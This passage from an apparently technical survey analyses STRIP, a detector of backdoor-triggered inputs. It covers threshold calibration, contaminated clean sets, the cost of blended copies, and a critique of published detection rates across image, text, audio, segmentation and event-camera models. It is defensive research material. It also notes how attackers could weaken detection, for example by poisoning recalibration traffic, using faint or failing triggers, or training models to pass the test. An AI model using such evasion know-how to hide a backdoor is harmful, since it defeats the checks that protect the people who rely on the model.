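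A few such texts would barely change the threshold. With 2,000 samples, five odd texts would make the 20th lowest score the 15th lowest among the ordinary ones. The threshold collapses only if odd texts fill most of the lowest 10 or 20 places, so they probably made up about 0.5% to 1% of the clean texts. The threshold for 5% is the 100th lowest score, which is high enough to avoid this problem.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger clean set would also solve the problem, because odd texts are rare. This would work if their 2,000 samples happened to include more odd texts than usual. But if odd texts really make up 1% of all complaints, a larger set will contain the same proportion of them and the threshold will stay the same.

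The same texts affect the normal fit differently from sorting. In an invented example, 1,980 clean texts have ordinary scores, with a mean of 1.2 bits and a standard deviation of 0.3, and another 20 score close to zero. Sorting sets the threshold at the 20th lowest score, which gives the 1% FRR the defender asked for. But that score is close to zero, so STRIP will miss any triggered input that scores slightly above it. The normal fit gives a threshold of 0.44 bits, which catches far more triggered inputs but flags about 1.6% of clean ones.

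Computing both thresholds is a useful check and takes almost no extra work. If the sorted threshold is much lower than the fitted one, there is a group of very low scores that someone should inspect. If the fitted threshold is much lower, or negative, the scores are bunched near zero and the fit is unsuitable.

The odd texts belong in the clean set if they are genuine. Users will keep sending texts like them, and if they are deleted, STRIP will flag those texts on top of the 1% the defender planned for. The defender would do better to accept a higher FRR, or to find out what the odd texts have in common and handle that kind of text separately.

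### Triggered samples in the clean set

Very low scores in the clean set can also signal a worse problem, that some of the samples contain the trigger. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 samples are triggered and all of them score lower than any clean sample. The threshold, set at the 20th lowest score, is then in the middle of the triggered group. About half of new triggered inputs would score above it, so the FAR is about 50%, while STRIP flags almost no clean inputs. With 20 triggered samples the FAR would be about 5%, and with 100 it would be about 80%.

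The fitted threshold is more robust to this kind of contamination, at least when the clean scores are high. With the CIFAR-10 mean of 0.97 and standard deviation of 0.30, replacing 100 of the 2,000 clean samples with triggered ones that score zero lowers the fitted threshold from 0.27 to 0.08 bits. STRIP would still catch the triggered images in the CIFAR-10 experiment, because their scores were almost exactly zero. The fitted threshold turns negative once the share of triggered samples reaches a point between 7% and 8%.

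Some other defences fail with much less contamination. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences, not including STRIP, with poisoned samples in their clean sets. One poisoned image among 100 cut the share of poisoned samples that a frequency-based detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. STRIP would also be vulnerable with a clean set that small, because at a 1% target its threshold would be the lowest of the 100 scores, and one triggered sample could raise the FAR to 50%. *SAGE* (2026) argues that some contamination is likely in clean sets of the size these defences assume.

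In production, contamination shows as a flag rate that stays well below the target. In the clean set, it shows as a cluster of scores near zero, usually with the same predicted class. People can't reliably find the contaminated inputs unaided. Zeng and colleagues found that human inspectors were good at spotting poisoned CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels, though they missed some. The inspectors did little better than chance when the attacker had subtly altered the image and left the label correct. A defender who has labels for the clean set should keep them for this check.

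The inspectors can use the scores to decide where to look. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) compares three ways to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, using reference sets of CIFAR-10 images contaminated with images from six other collections. The table shows the resulting rates, averaged over the six collections.

| Share of contaminated samples | Keep everything | Delete the most suspicious samples | Label 50 and delete only the real outliers |
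|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

When Bashari and colleagues kept every sample in a contaminated reference set, the test became too cautious and detected fewer outliers. With 5% contamination, it would have detected almost twice as many if the reference set had been perfectly clean. Deleting suspicious samples unchecked made the test not cautious enough, because this removed genuine samples too. Having a person label the 50 most suspicious samples and deleting only the confirmed outliers worked best. For STRIP, a person would examine the 50 lowest-scoring samples, which only helps if they can recognise a trigger. Bashari and colleagues also assume that nobody designed the outliers to defeat the procedure, but an attacker might.

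### Live inputs and classes unlike the clean set

The threshold is reliable only if the clean samples resemble the inputs the model will receive. A clean set of daytime photographs is a poor guide to setting the threshold for a camera that also runs at night. A nearly black photograph affects its blended copies as little as an input given too little weight in the blend, so night photographs could have low scores and often be falsely flagged. Inputs that confuse the model more than the clean set did would have higher scores, and the flag rate would fall below the target.

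The clean samples used to set the threshold should come from data the model was not trained on. A model is usually more confident about its training data, which could lower the scores and hence the threshold.

A shift of this kind changes the whole distribution of live scores, while an attack only adds a small number of very low scores. The defender can tell the two apart by comparing the median live score with the median of the clean set, because nearly all live inputs are clean and a few triggered ones hardly change the median.

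Even when the clean set matches the live inputs overall, the FRR may vary greatly between classes. With ten equally common classes, an overall rate of 1% could mean 10% for one class and zero for the other nine. This could happen if that class has features so distinctive that they survive blending. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) similarly notes that ordinary conformal p-values work for detecting inputs that are unusual overall but are generally not effective for detecting those that are unusual only for their own kind.

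One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. *NTD* (2021), which presents another run-time detector of triggered inputs, does this for classes where a mistake would be especially serious, such as an administrator in a face-recognition system. For STRIP, the defender would have to group the clean samples by predicted class, since the true class of a live input is unknown. Separate thresholds also require a lot of data. Two thousand samples spread over ten classes leave 200 per class, with the wide error range shown earlier. Spread over the 43 classes of GTSRB, they leave about 46 per class, too few to set a 1% threshold.

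Separate class thresholds can also weaken detection. The model assigns triggered inputs to the target class, so only that class's threshold determines whether they are caught. If clean inputs in the target class have low scores, its threshold will be lower than the overall one.

### A changed model

Gao and colleagues stress that each threshold is specific to one model. They trained five CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, varying the transparency of the trigger, and the thresholds at a 0.5% FRR ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 bits. Changing the architecture can have a larger effect. At a 1% FRR, their 20-layer traffic-sign network had a threshold of 0.083 bits, and a 44-layer version had a threshold of 0.034 bits. A defender who switched to the deeper network but kept the old threshold would flag more than 5% of clean inputs.

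Detectors that use one threshold for many models can fail in a similar way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test for backdoors in a model's weights, with a threshold based on models trained with a single recipe. The test wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms.

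Some changes to a model alter its entropy scores without affecting its measured accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common way to make a model less overconfident, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This changes the entropy scores but not the predicted classes. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware may also shift the scores.

### When to recalibrate

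The defender should set a new threshold after any change to the model, the preprocessing, the blending weights, the blending images or the number of copies, or when inputs start coming from a new source. Otherwise, the usual reason to reset it is a lasting shift in the flag rate or median score. Scoring 2,000 clean samples takes the same computation as testing 2,000 live inputs, so there is little reason to delay.

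The clean scores are worth plotting before using the new threshold. A strange distribution can be a sign of the problems described above, or that the attacker trained the model to pass the test.

Recalibrating on live traffic is convenient but risky. An attacker who knows the defender does this could send triggered inputs until they make up a few percent of the new set, with the effects calculated earlier. Leaving out flagged inputs doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes the lowest 1% of the clean scores. Even if nothing else changed, the next threshold would flag about 2% of clean inputs and the one after that about 3%. New samples should come from a source that outsiders can't write to, or someone should check the lowest-scoring ones by hand.

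### What to do with flagged inputs

Gao and colleagues propose that the system reject a flagged input and alert the user, who can then inspect it, perhaps discover the trigger and repair the model. When attacks are rare, most flags will be false alarms, so rejection has to be tolerable to ordinary users. Depending on the service, rejection might mean asking for another photograph or sending the case to a person.

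The p-values help to decide which flagged inputs to inspect first. Out of 10,000 clean inputs, about 100 will fall below a 1% threshold, but only about five will score lower than all 2,000 clean samples. An inspector with limited time can start with the inputs that score that low.

Bates and colleagues also show how to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. This would suit a defender who checks a large batch at once, but it needs many clean samples. With 10,000 inputs, 2,000 clean samples and a 10% limit on that rate, the standard procedure flags either at least 50 inputs or none. It would need about 100,000 clean samples to flag a single triggered input.

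Confirmed triggered inputs are worth keeping because the defender can use them to make a first estimate of the FAR for the trigger in their own model, and to check whether a different threshold or blending weight would catch more of them.

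## Choosing the number of blended copies and estimating the cost

The model must run once for each blended copy, so the compute STRIP needs depends mainly on N, the number of copies per input. Gao and colleagues mostly used 100 copies, which is still a common choice. *TimeGuard* (2026), which adapts STRIP to models that forecast time series, also blends each test input with 100 clean samples. Using fewer copies takes less compute but makes the entropy score noisier.

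### The rule for choosing N

Gao and colleagues looked for a smaller N by varying it from 2 to 100 with their 20-layer traffic-sign network and comparing the scores of clean and triggered signs. With around ten copies, the highest triggered score was already below the lowest clean score, so a threshold between them separated the groups without error.

A defender has no triggered signs, so they can't repeat this comparison. Gao and colleagues suggest using the standard deviation of the clean scores instead. It falls as N grows, and the defender raises N until it no longer changes much. This rule also gave N = 10 for the traffic-sign network. In their second paper, Gao and colleagues used the rule to choose N = 20 for two text classifiers and N = 10 for a speech-command model. They don't define how small the change must be, so two defenders could choose different values of N from the same measurements.

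### Why the standard deviation levels off

Scores differ among clean inputs for two reasons. Some inputs tend to produce higher-entropy blends than others, whichever clean images the defender draws. An input's score also depends on which images are drawn, because its entropy varies from blend to blend.

For a clean input x, write m(x) for the average entropy over all possible blending images and v(x) for the variance of the entropy from one blend to the next. The score averages N independent draws, so for that input it has variance v(x)/N. Across all clean inputs,

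Var(score) = Var[m(x)] + E[v(x)] / N

where E is the average over inputs. More copies shrink the second term, but they have no effect on the first, so the standard deviation levels off at the spread between inputs.

The table shows results for a standard deviation of 0.30 bits between inputs, which roughly matches the CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger, and 0.60 bits within an input, which is an invented figure. The last column uses that model's mean clean score of 0.97 and the normal fit.

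| N | Variance between inputs | Variance within an input, divided by N | Standard deviation of the scores | Threshold at a 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0036 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Increasing the number of copies from 2 to 10 cuts the standard deviation by about a third, but increasing it from 10 to 100 cuts it by only another 14%. A larger N helps by raising the threshold at the same FRR. With two copies, the fitted threshold is negative and therefore useless.

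A defender can score the clean set once with 100 blended copies per input, save the entropy of every copy, and average the first N entropies for each input. These averages give the standard deviation and the threshold for any N up to 100, without a separate run for each N.

### Why the rule does not guarantee a low FAR

The rule uses only clean inputs, so it can't show how many triggered inputs STRIP will miss. That number depends on how often the trigger still works after blending.

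If a trigger fails in 10% of copies, and a copy again counts as 0 bits when the trigger works and 0.97 when it fails, one failure in ten copies gives a score of 0.097, which is below the table's threshold of 0.14. Two failures give 0.194, and STRIP misses the input. The chance of two or more failures, and therefore the FAR, would be about 26%. With 20 copies the FAR would be about 4%, and with 100 it would be practically zero. The standard deviation hardly changes between 20 and 100 copies, but a defender who stopped at 10 because the curve looked flat enough would miss about a quarter of the triggered inputs.

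The trigger in the traffic-sign experiment probably survived nearly every blend, which would explain why ten copies were enough. A defender can't count on that, so has some reason to choose a larger N than the rule suggests if resources allow.

A larger N doesn't help against a trigger that fails often. At a failure rate of 40%, the average triggered score is 0.39 bits, which is above every threshold in the table. With ten copies, STRIP would catch about 5% of these inputs, the ones where the trigger happens to fail on at most one copy. With 100 copies, it would catch under 1%.

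Gao and colleagues measured error rates for text and audio with N = 100, but they measured running times with N = 20 for text and N = 10 for audio. They do not report error rates for these smaller values of N.

### The published running times

Gao and colleagues measured running times on a Tesla K80, a 2014 graphics processor (GPU) that Google's Colab service offered for free. The absolute times are now dated, but their ratios still help to explain how much computation STRIP needs.

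For the traffic-sign network, creating ten blended copies took 0.1 ms and running them through the model took 6.025 ms, for a total of 6.125 ms. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 ms. Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as "1.32 times longer" than the original inference time. This figure is 6.125 divided by 4.63, so it counts only the detection time. If the ordinary prediction and the detection run one after the other, they take 10.755 ms, about 2.3 times as long as the prediction alone.

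The times for text and audio are harder to interpret because Gao and colleagues do not make clear whether the time STRIP "takes" includes the ordinary prediction. They list the resulting ratios alongside the 1.32 for images, which suggests that these times are also for detection alone. The table shows both interpretations.

| Task | N | Ordinary prediction (ms) | Reported STRIP time (ms) | Slowdown if this is added time | Slowdown if this is total time |
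|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 10 | 4.63 | 6.125 | 2.3× | (it is added time) |
| Film reviews | 20 | 11.77 | 49.33 | 5.2× | 4.2× |
| Consumer complaints | 20 | 83.56 | 117.8 | 2.4× | 1.4× |
| Speech commands | 10 | 1.58 | 2.56 | 2.6× | 1.6× |

The two text classifiers have the same type of architecture and use the same N, but STRIP slows them down by very different factors. The factor is smaller for the complaints model mainly because its ordinary prediction is so slow. That prediction took seven times as long as the film-review model's on texts only 50% longer, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why. A low slowdown factor can therefore reflect slow ordinary prediction as much as a fast test.

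In their 2021 survey, Guo and colleagues wrote that STRIP takes more than six times as long to run as the original model. None of the figures for images supports this. The claim may come from misreading the 6.125 ms as a ratio.

### Why ten predictions took little longer than one

A GPU can process many images at once, and a single small image leaves most of it idle. Much of the 4.63 ms for an ordinary prediction was probably spent on steps that take the same time for one image as for ten, such as starting the computation for each layer.

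The time for a larger batch can be roughly estimated by assuming that each batch takes a fixed time plus a constant time per image. One image took 4.63 ms and ten took 6.025 ms, so each additional image took about 0.155 ms and the fixed time was about 4.475 ms. On these figures, running the original input in the same batch as its ten copies would take 6.28 ms including the blending, or about 1.4 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Gao and colleagues describe feeding the input and its copies to the model together. The figure of 2.3 times applies to a system that runs the input and the batch of copies one after the other.

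The traffic-sign network is tiny by current standards, with about 277,000 parameters and input images of 32 by 32 pixels. A larger model can use a GPU's full capacity with only a few images, and extra copies then add nearly as much computing time as separate predictions.

### Latency and throughput

The measurements above are of latency, how long one user waits for an answer, on an otherwise idle GPU. A busy service already groups inputs from many users into full batches, so it has no idle capacity for the copies. Each input then takes about as much GPU time as N + 1 ordinary predictions, which reduces throughput, the number of inputs the system can handle per second.

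If the estimate of 0.155 ms per image holds for large batches, the K80 could classify about 6,450 traffic signs a second without STRIP, about 590 with ten copies per sign, and 64 with 100 copies. Ten copies add less than 2 ms to a single prediction on an idle GPU, but a system already running at full capacity would need 11 times as much hardware to maintain its throughput.

Gao and colleagues suggest running the copies in parallel on separate replicas of the model, which reduces latency but not total computation. *IBD-PSC* (2024) describes a detector that runs each input through n altered versions of the model, and gives an equation for the same trade-off. Memory multiplied by time is n times that of an ordinary prediction, so a defender can reduce the time only by using more memory.

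Two defences can rank differently on latency and throughput. *BDFirewall* (2025) reports times for ZIP and SampDetox, which both use diffusion models to remove triggers from images. ZIP took 7.49 seconds for one image, while SampDetox took 0.40. ZIP was faster on a batch of 64, taking 39.68 seconds to SampDetox's 118.77, because it packs all 64 images into one larger image. A defender should therefore time STRIP with the batch size they expect to use.

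### STRIP compared with other detectors

Three papers compare the speed of STRIP with that of their own detectors. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes multiplying an image's pixel values by several factors and checking whether the predicted label stays the same. On the same hardware, with all versions of an image in one batch, this test was faster than STRIP and about 5% slower than an ordinary prediction. *IBD-PSC* reports that its method was at least as fast as STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, which tests how an image's label responds to different kinds of corruption. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) timed STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and a new detector for models that match images with text. The new detector was the fastest of the four on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

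In each case the researchers compared STRIP with their own method, and the results for SCALE-UP and *IBD-PSC* also depend on generous assumptions. The *IBD-PSC* comparison assumes that the defender has loaded every model and image in advance, with the altered models on different machines. Under these conditions, even a method that needs many predictions adds little latency. On a busy service, the number of predictions per input is a better guide to the computing load. SCALE-UP's example setting uses five scaled images and *IBD-PSC* uses five altered models, so both should need about half as much computation as STRIP with ten copies.

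For large language models, even one additional run may take too much computation, as *SpecGuard* (2026) argues for detectors that have to check every query. *ConfGuard* (2025) reports an average latency of 5.42 seconds for a Llama model without a defence. Latency rose to 7.33 seconds with a filter that uses a second model to measure how surprising the text is, but only to 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard, which monitors the model's output as it appears. Generating even ten extra answers per query would take far more computation than either defence.

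### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to reduce the running time is to put the input and its copies in one batch, which helps as long as the GPU has spare capacity. Lowering N helps on any hardware but may miss less reliable triggers.

The defender can also reduce the noise at small N by blending every input with the same N images. Some clean images produce uncertain blends with almost anything, so if the defender draws new images for each input, part of the noise comes from the draw. A fixed set affects all inputs alike, and calibrating the threshold with the same set accounts for that effect. But one bad blending image, such as a nearly blank one, then affects every score, so the defender should compare several sets on clean inputs before choosing one.

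Another option is to stop early on inputs that are clearly clean. Entropy is never negative, so the sum over the copies can't fall. Once it exceeds N times the threshold, the remaining copies can't bring the final score back below the threshold. For the CIFAR-10 model, with a threshold of 0.28 and N = 100, a clean input with the average score of 0.97 passes the required 28 bits after about 29 copies. For the traffic-sign model, with a threshold of 0.081 and a mean of 0.53, it takes about 16.

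Early stopping flags exactly the same inputs as the full test if the score is the mean entropy. It doesn't work for the entropy of the mean output, which can fall as more copies are added. The copies also have to run in several smaller batches, so inputs with low scores take longer. On the K80 estimate, ten batches of ten would take about 60 ms, compared with 20 ms for one batch of 100. Early stopping therefore suits a busy service better than one that must answer every input quickly.

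A defender can also run a quick test on every input and a slower one only on the inputs that the first test flags. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) does this, and its two steps took 0.27 and 22.12 seconds per sample for traffic signs. If the first step flagged 1% of inputs, the average would be about 0.49 seconds. The two-prediction test of Xue and colleagues could similarly select inputs for STRIP. In their experiments, it flagged about 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Running STRIP with 100 copies on only those images would bring the average to about 12 predictions per clean input, down from 101. But the combination would miss any triggered input that either test missed.

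Finally, the defender can test only predictions that would do serious harm if they were wrong. A face-recognition system might run STRIP only when the model identifies someone as an administrator. If that happens for 2% of inputs, 100 copies add an average of two predictions per input. The model has to make its ordinary prediction first, so anyone identified as an administrator waits for both that prediction and the test. The tested classes also need their own threshold. This approach does not protect against a backdoor whose target class the defender wrongly considered harmless.

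If the system can reverse its decisions, it can also release the prediction immediately and run STRIP later, when the hardware is less busy. This adds no delay for users, but the system will act on a triggered input until STRIP detects it. That may be acceptable for sorting complaints, but not for opening a door.

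## Detection rates on images

To measure how well STRIP works on images, Gao and colleagues acted as both attacker and defender. For each model in their main experiments, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, using 100 blended copies of each, and set the threshold from the clean images' scores.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
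|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 99.86% | 1.1% | 1.85% | not reported |
| MNIST, heart | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but zero misses out of 2,000 is compatible with a true false acceptance rate (FAR) of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Each row seems to come from a single trained model, so the table can't show how much the FAR would vary if an attacker trained the same backdoor again.

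Gao and colleagues write that an FRR of 1% always keeps the FAR below 1%, but at that FRR, STRIP missed 37 of the 2,000 MNIST digits with the square trigger, a FAR of 1.85%. If the true FAR were 1%, that many misses would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. They also give an overall average FAR of 0.46%, which is 1.85% divided by four. The table has five rows, so the average should be 0.37%.

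For the heart-shaped trigger, lowering the FRR from 1% to 0.5% would prevent about 10 false alarms among the 2,000 clean digits. But it would also lower the threshold from 0.0235 to 0.0057 bits, so the 30 triggered digits that scored between those values would be missed.

### Large triggers and several triggers at once

Some defences work badly against large triggers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for an unusually small change that makes the model assign every image to one class, so it can miss a trigger that covers the whole image. STRIP doesn't have to find the trigger, so the trigger's size should matter less. Gao and colleagues tested this with a picture of Hello Kitty, 70% transparent and spread over the entire CIFAR-10 image. The model assigned 99.98% of the triggered images to the target class, and STRIP caught every triggered image in the test.

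However, the margin between triggered and clean scores was thin. The highest triggered score was 0.0024 bits and the lowest clean score was 0.0035, compared with 0.005 and 0.092 for the large trigger in the table. A defender who accepts an FRR of 1% would set the threshold above all these triggered scores and still catch every triggered input. But Gao and colleagues report 0% for both error rates, which requires a threshold between the two groups. One new clean image with a slightly lower score could fall below that threshold and raise the FRR above 0%.

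STRIP was also tested on two CIFAR-10 models, each trained with ten triggers shaped like the digits zero to nine. In one model, every trigger had its own target class. STRIP caught every triggered image for most of the classes. Its highest false acceptance rate was 0.1%, for the trigger that led to "airplane", at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. In the other model, all ten triggers led to the same class, and STRIP caught every triggered image.

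The number of triggers in a model makes little difference to STRIP because each input carries only one, and the clean images blended with it carry none. But when each trigger has its own target class, the flagged inputs are spread over all ten classes, so the defender can't recognise the backdoor by one class that keeps turning up.

### Shallow and deep networks

The MNIST network in the main experiments was very small, with two convolutional layers, two dense layers and about 81,000 parameters. When Gao and colleagues repeated the square-trigger test with an eight-layer network, the FAR at a 1% FRR fell from 1.85% to 0%. At a 0.5% FRR, the FAR was 0.03%. That is less than one image in 2,000, so they must have tested more than 2,000 images or averaged several runs.

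For CIFAR-10, they made the opposite change, replacing the eight-layer network with one that had two convolutional layers and one dense layer. The smaller network's accuracy was about 70%, compared with 87% for the larger one. With the large trigger, the FAR rose from 0% to 0.6% at an FRR of 1%, and to 0.9% at an FRR of 0.5%.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a deeper network might help for two reasons. It may memorise the trigger more firmly, which keeps the scores of triggered images low. It may also learn the clean classes in more detail, so blending disturbs its predictions more and few clean images score close to zero.

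Their second paper gives some evidence against the latter reason. Gao and colleagues compared networks of 20 and 44 layers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. STRIP caught every triggered image with all four models, so the FAR could not improve. As on GTSRB, the deeper network had a lower threshold on CIFAR-10, at 0.211 bits instead of 0.252 for a 1% FRR. Its lowest clean scores were therefore closer to zero, when they should have been further from it if the explanation were right. The experiments suggest that STRIP works less well on very small networks, but they give little reason to expect further gains beyond about eight layers.

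### Missed inputs whose trigger had already failed

Gao and colleagues examined ten triggered images that STRIP had missed with the shallow CIFAR-10 network. The network assigned only four of them to the target class, "horse". It classified three correctly and gave the remaining three some other wrong label. In a couple of the images, the trigger was hard to make out.

A trigger that fails at full strength will usually fail in the blended copies too, because blending makes it fainter. The copies then behave like those of a clean input, so the score is high and STRIP misses the image. The attack success rate for the shallow network was around 99%, which means the trigger failed in about 20 of 2,000 triggered images. STRIP missed only 12 at an FRR of 1%, so failed triggers could account for most of the misses.

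The effective FAR excludes triggered inputs that fail to reach the target class. Gao and colleagues give both the raw and effective FAR for a speech-command model with a noise trigger and an attack success rate of 98.36%. At an FRR of 5%, the raw FAR was 4.05% and the effective FAR was 2.40%. With 2,000 triggered inputs, that is 81 misses, 33 of which had failed to reach the target class. An attack success rate of 98.36% implies about 33 failures in 2,000, so STRIP seems to have missed nearly all the inputs on which the trigger failed.

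Leaving out triggered images that fail to fool the model is fair when measuring how many successful attacks get past STRIP. If the model still recognises a stop sign with a trigger on it as a stop sign, the attacker has gained nothing from that image, whether or not STRIP flags it.

It is less fair when the defender also relies on STRIP to warn that the model has a backdoor. An attacker whose trigger fails once can try again, and a camera may photograph the same sticker many times from different angles. Each time STRIP misses a failed trigger, the defender loses a chance to discover the trigger before it works. A failed trigger can also do harm if it makes the model choose a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. That may have happened with three of the ten images above, although a network with 70% accuracy makes many mistakes without a trigger.

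The calculation can also make STRIP look better than it is. The published effective FARs are all multiples of 1/2,000, so Gao and colleagues apparently excluded triggered inputs that didn't reach the target class from the misses but still divided by all 2,000 triggered inputs. This hardly matters if nearly every trigger works. But if only 1,000 of the 2,000 reach the target class and STRIP misses 100 of those, dividing by 2,000 gives 5%, even though STRIP missed 10% of the successful attacks.

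The raw and effective FAR can differ widely. For another noise trigger, the raw FAR fell from 17.65% at an FRR of 0.5% to 6.95% at an FRR of 5%. Gao and colleagues write that only 5 of the 2,000 triggered inputs kept their effect. They must mean 5 of the inputs STRIP missed, because it caught more than 80% of the 2,000 and could hardly have done so if almost none of the triggers worked. On that reading, the effective FAR was about 0.25% across this range of FRRs.

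The correction barely changes the MNIST result. With an attack success rate of 99.86%, the trigger would have failed on only about 3 of the 2,000 triggered digits, so at least about 34 of the 37 inputs missed at a 1% FRR must have carried working triggers.

### A model from another team

Nearly all these figures come from models that Gao and colleagues backdoored themselves. In their second paper, they also tested a public model released by the Neural Cleanse team, a LeNet (a small early image network) whose trigger was a white 2×2-pixel square in the bottom-right corner. STRIP did noticeably worse on this model, with an FAR of 7.30% at an FRR of 3% and 5.95% at 5%. The claim in the paper's abstract that STRIP always reaches 0% on vision tasks does not hold for this model.

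Gao and colleagues point to the model's lower attack success rate of 97.44%, but failed triggers can explain only part of the FAR. Even if the misses at an FRR of 3% included all of the 2.56% of inputs whose triggers failed, the remaining misses, 4.74% of all triggered inputs, would have had working triggers. Either the tiny trigger or the small network could have contributed.

### A second team's measurements

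Xue and colleagues reimplemented STRIP to compare it with their own two-prediction test. Their results were much worse than the original ones.

| Dataset | Trigger intensity | Attack success rate | Clean images flagged (FRR) | Triggered images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 99.47% | 32.60% | 63.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 99.77% | 10.43% | 96.32% |
| GTSRB | 0.2 | 97.89% | 11.20% | 73.95% |

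The detection rates understate the difference from Gao and colleagues' results because the false rejection rates (FRRs) are high. On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed 3.68% of triggered images and flagged more than 10% of clean ones. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it missed none and flagged 0.5% of clean images. Failed triggers don't explain the gap, because on GTSRB STRIP missed 26.05% of triggered images, but the trigger had failed on only about 2%.

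Both error rates here were worse than in the original tests, so the clean and triggered scores must have overlapped more. The main cause must be something that affects the scores themselves, such as the trigger, the network, the blending or the number of copies. A badly chosen threshold would have raised one error rate and lowered the other.

Xue and colleagues think STRIP missed images because blending destroyed the faint triggers. The results fit this explanation, since STRIP caught the most images with the strongest trigger and the fewest with the faintest. But the three experiments also used different datasets, trigger shapes and network designs. The Fashion-MNIST trigger consisted of four thin bars in the corners, and the other two were squares of four by four pixels. Faintness alone can't explain the misses, because Gao and colleagues caught 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images carrying a 90% transparent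 trigger.

The blending weights could matter a lot with faint triggers. If the intensity is a fraction of full brightness, the Fashion-MNIST trigger adds about 38 brightness levels out of 255. Half-and-half blending would reduce this to 19 levels, whereas plain addition could keep all 38. Xue and colleagues don't report the weights, the number of copies or how they chose the threshold. Their experiment is good evidence that a reasonable attempt at STRIP can perform poorly against faint triggers, but it can't show how much detection would improve with better settings.

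### Semantic segmentation

In 2026, several teams applied STRIP to models that do more than give one label to a still image. STRIP works on these models only if the trigger stays effective after blending and the score measures the part of the output that the attack changes.

Zhang and colleagues met neither condition reliably in their test on road scenes, where STRIP caught at most 11% of triggered images.

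Their score combines the entropies of all the pixels, but, as they explain, the attacks change labels only locally. One attack relabels cars as road and leaves the other pixels unchanged, so the combined score barely changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car fills 5% of the image, that the average pixel entropy of a clean image is 1 bit, and that the trigger reduces the entropy of the car's pixels to zero. If the score is a simple average, it falls from 1 to 0.95 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.3 bits between images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the AUC would be about 0.55. At an FRR of 1%, STRIP would detect about 1.5% of triggered images, even though the trigger worked perfectly in every copy.

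The trigger probably didn't work perfectly. A backdoor that turns cars into road needs a car as well as the trigger, and blending in a second street scene disturbs the car. This makes it similar to a source-specific trigger. Blending may also have too little effect on the rest of the picture. Most driving scenes have road at the bottom and sky at the top, so a blend of two scenes still looks like road and sky in those places, and the clean entropy there would already be low.

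Scoring each region, or each object the model finds, would dilute the signal less. The detector would still have to handle regions such as the sky, where even clean images may have low entropy.

### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a scene and gives each box a class and a confidence. It first proposes many overlapping boxes, then discards the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a detector propose thousands of extra boxes when the trigger is present. Non-maximum suppression removes most of them, so the final boxes stay much the same but take longer to compute. In the strongest setting, the average time for this step rose from 0.165 to 6.66 milliseconds.

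The detector was a spiking neural network, in which each neuron accumulates input over time and fires when the total passes a limit. Its input came from an event camera, which records each change in a pixel's brightness and when it happened. The trigger was extra events scattered across several frames.

Baek and colleagues replaced the entropy with a score based on confidence. They blended each input half-and-half with each of 50 clean images. For each blended copy, they took the highest confidence the detector gave to the target class, or zero if it found no object of that class, and averaged these values. They treated a high average as suspicious because a conventional trigger would keep producing the target class. They tested 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs. With the strongest noise they tried, STRIP caught 2.7% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 1%, and 9.9% at 5%. The AUC was 0.547.

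STRIP had little chance of doing better, because it computes its score only from the final boxes, and this backdoor leaves them nearly unchanged rather than redirecting inputs to a target class.

The blending also seems to have been too strong for this score. The detector kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25, and the average score was 0.0141 for clean inputs and 0.0180 for triggered ones. The target class therefore appeared in at most 5.6% of the clean inputs' copies and 7.2% of the triggered inputs' copies, and all the other copies scored zero. With so many zeros, even a backdoor that did change the class might have been hard to detect.

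The attack clearly changes the number of boxes present before the clean-up. Baek and colleagues recommend monitoring that number and how long the clean-up takes. Neither check requires blending.

### Triggers in the timing of events

A trigger in the same kind of input can consist only of timing. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) trained spiking classifiers to respond to a trigger that changes when events happen but not which pixels they happen at. One version moves all the events into a single time step out of 16, leaving the number of events at each pixel unchanged. In the strongest settings, the model assigned every triggered input from other classes to the target class.

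Like conventional backdoors, this one sends any input to one class, so STRIP's basic assumption holds. Whether STRIP can detect it depends on how the defender blends two recordings. Riaño and colleagues built two versions of the test, both of which make 100 blended copies of each input using a pool of 200 clean recordings. They scored 150 test samples from classes other than the target.

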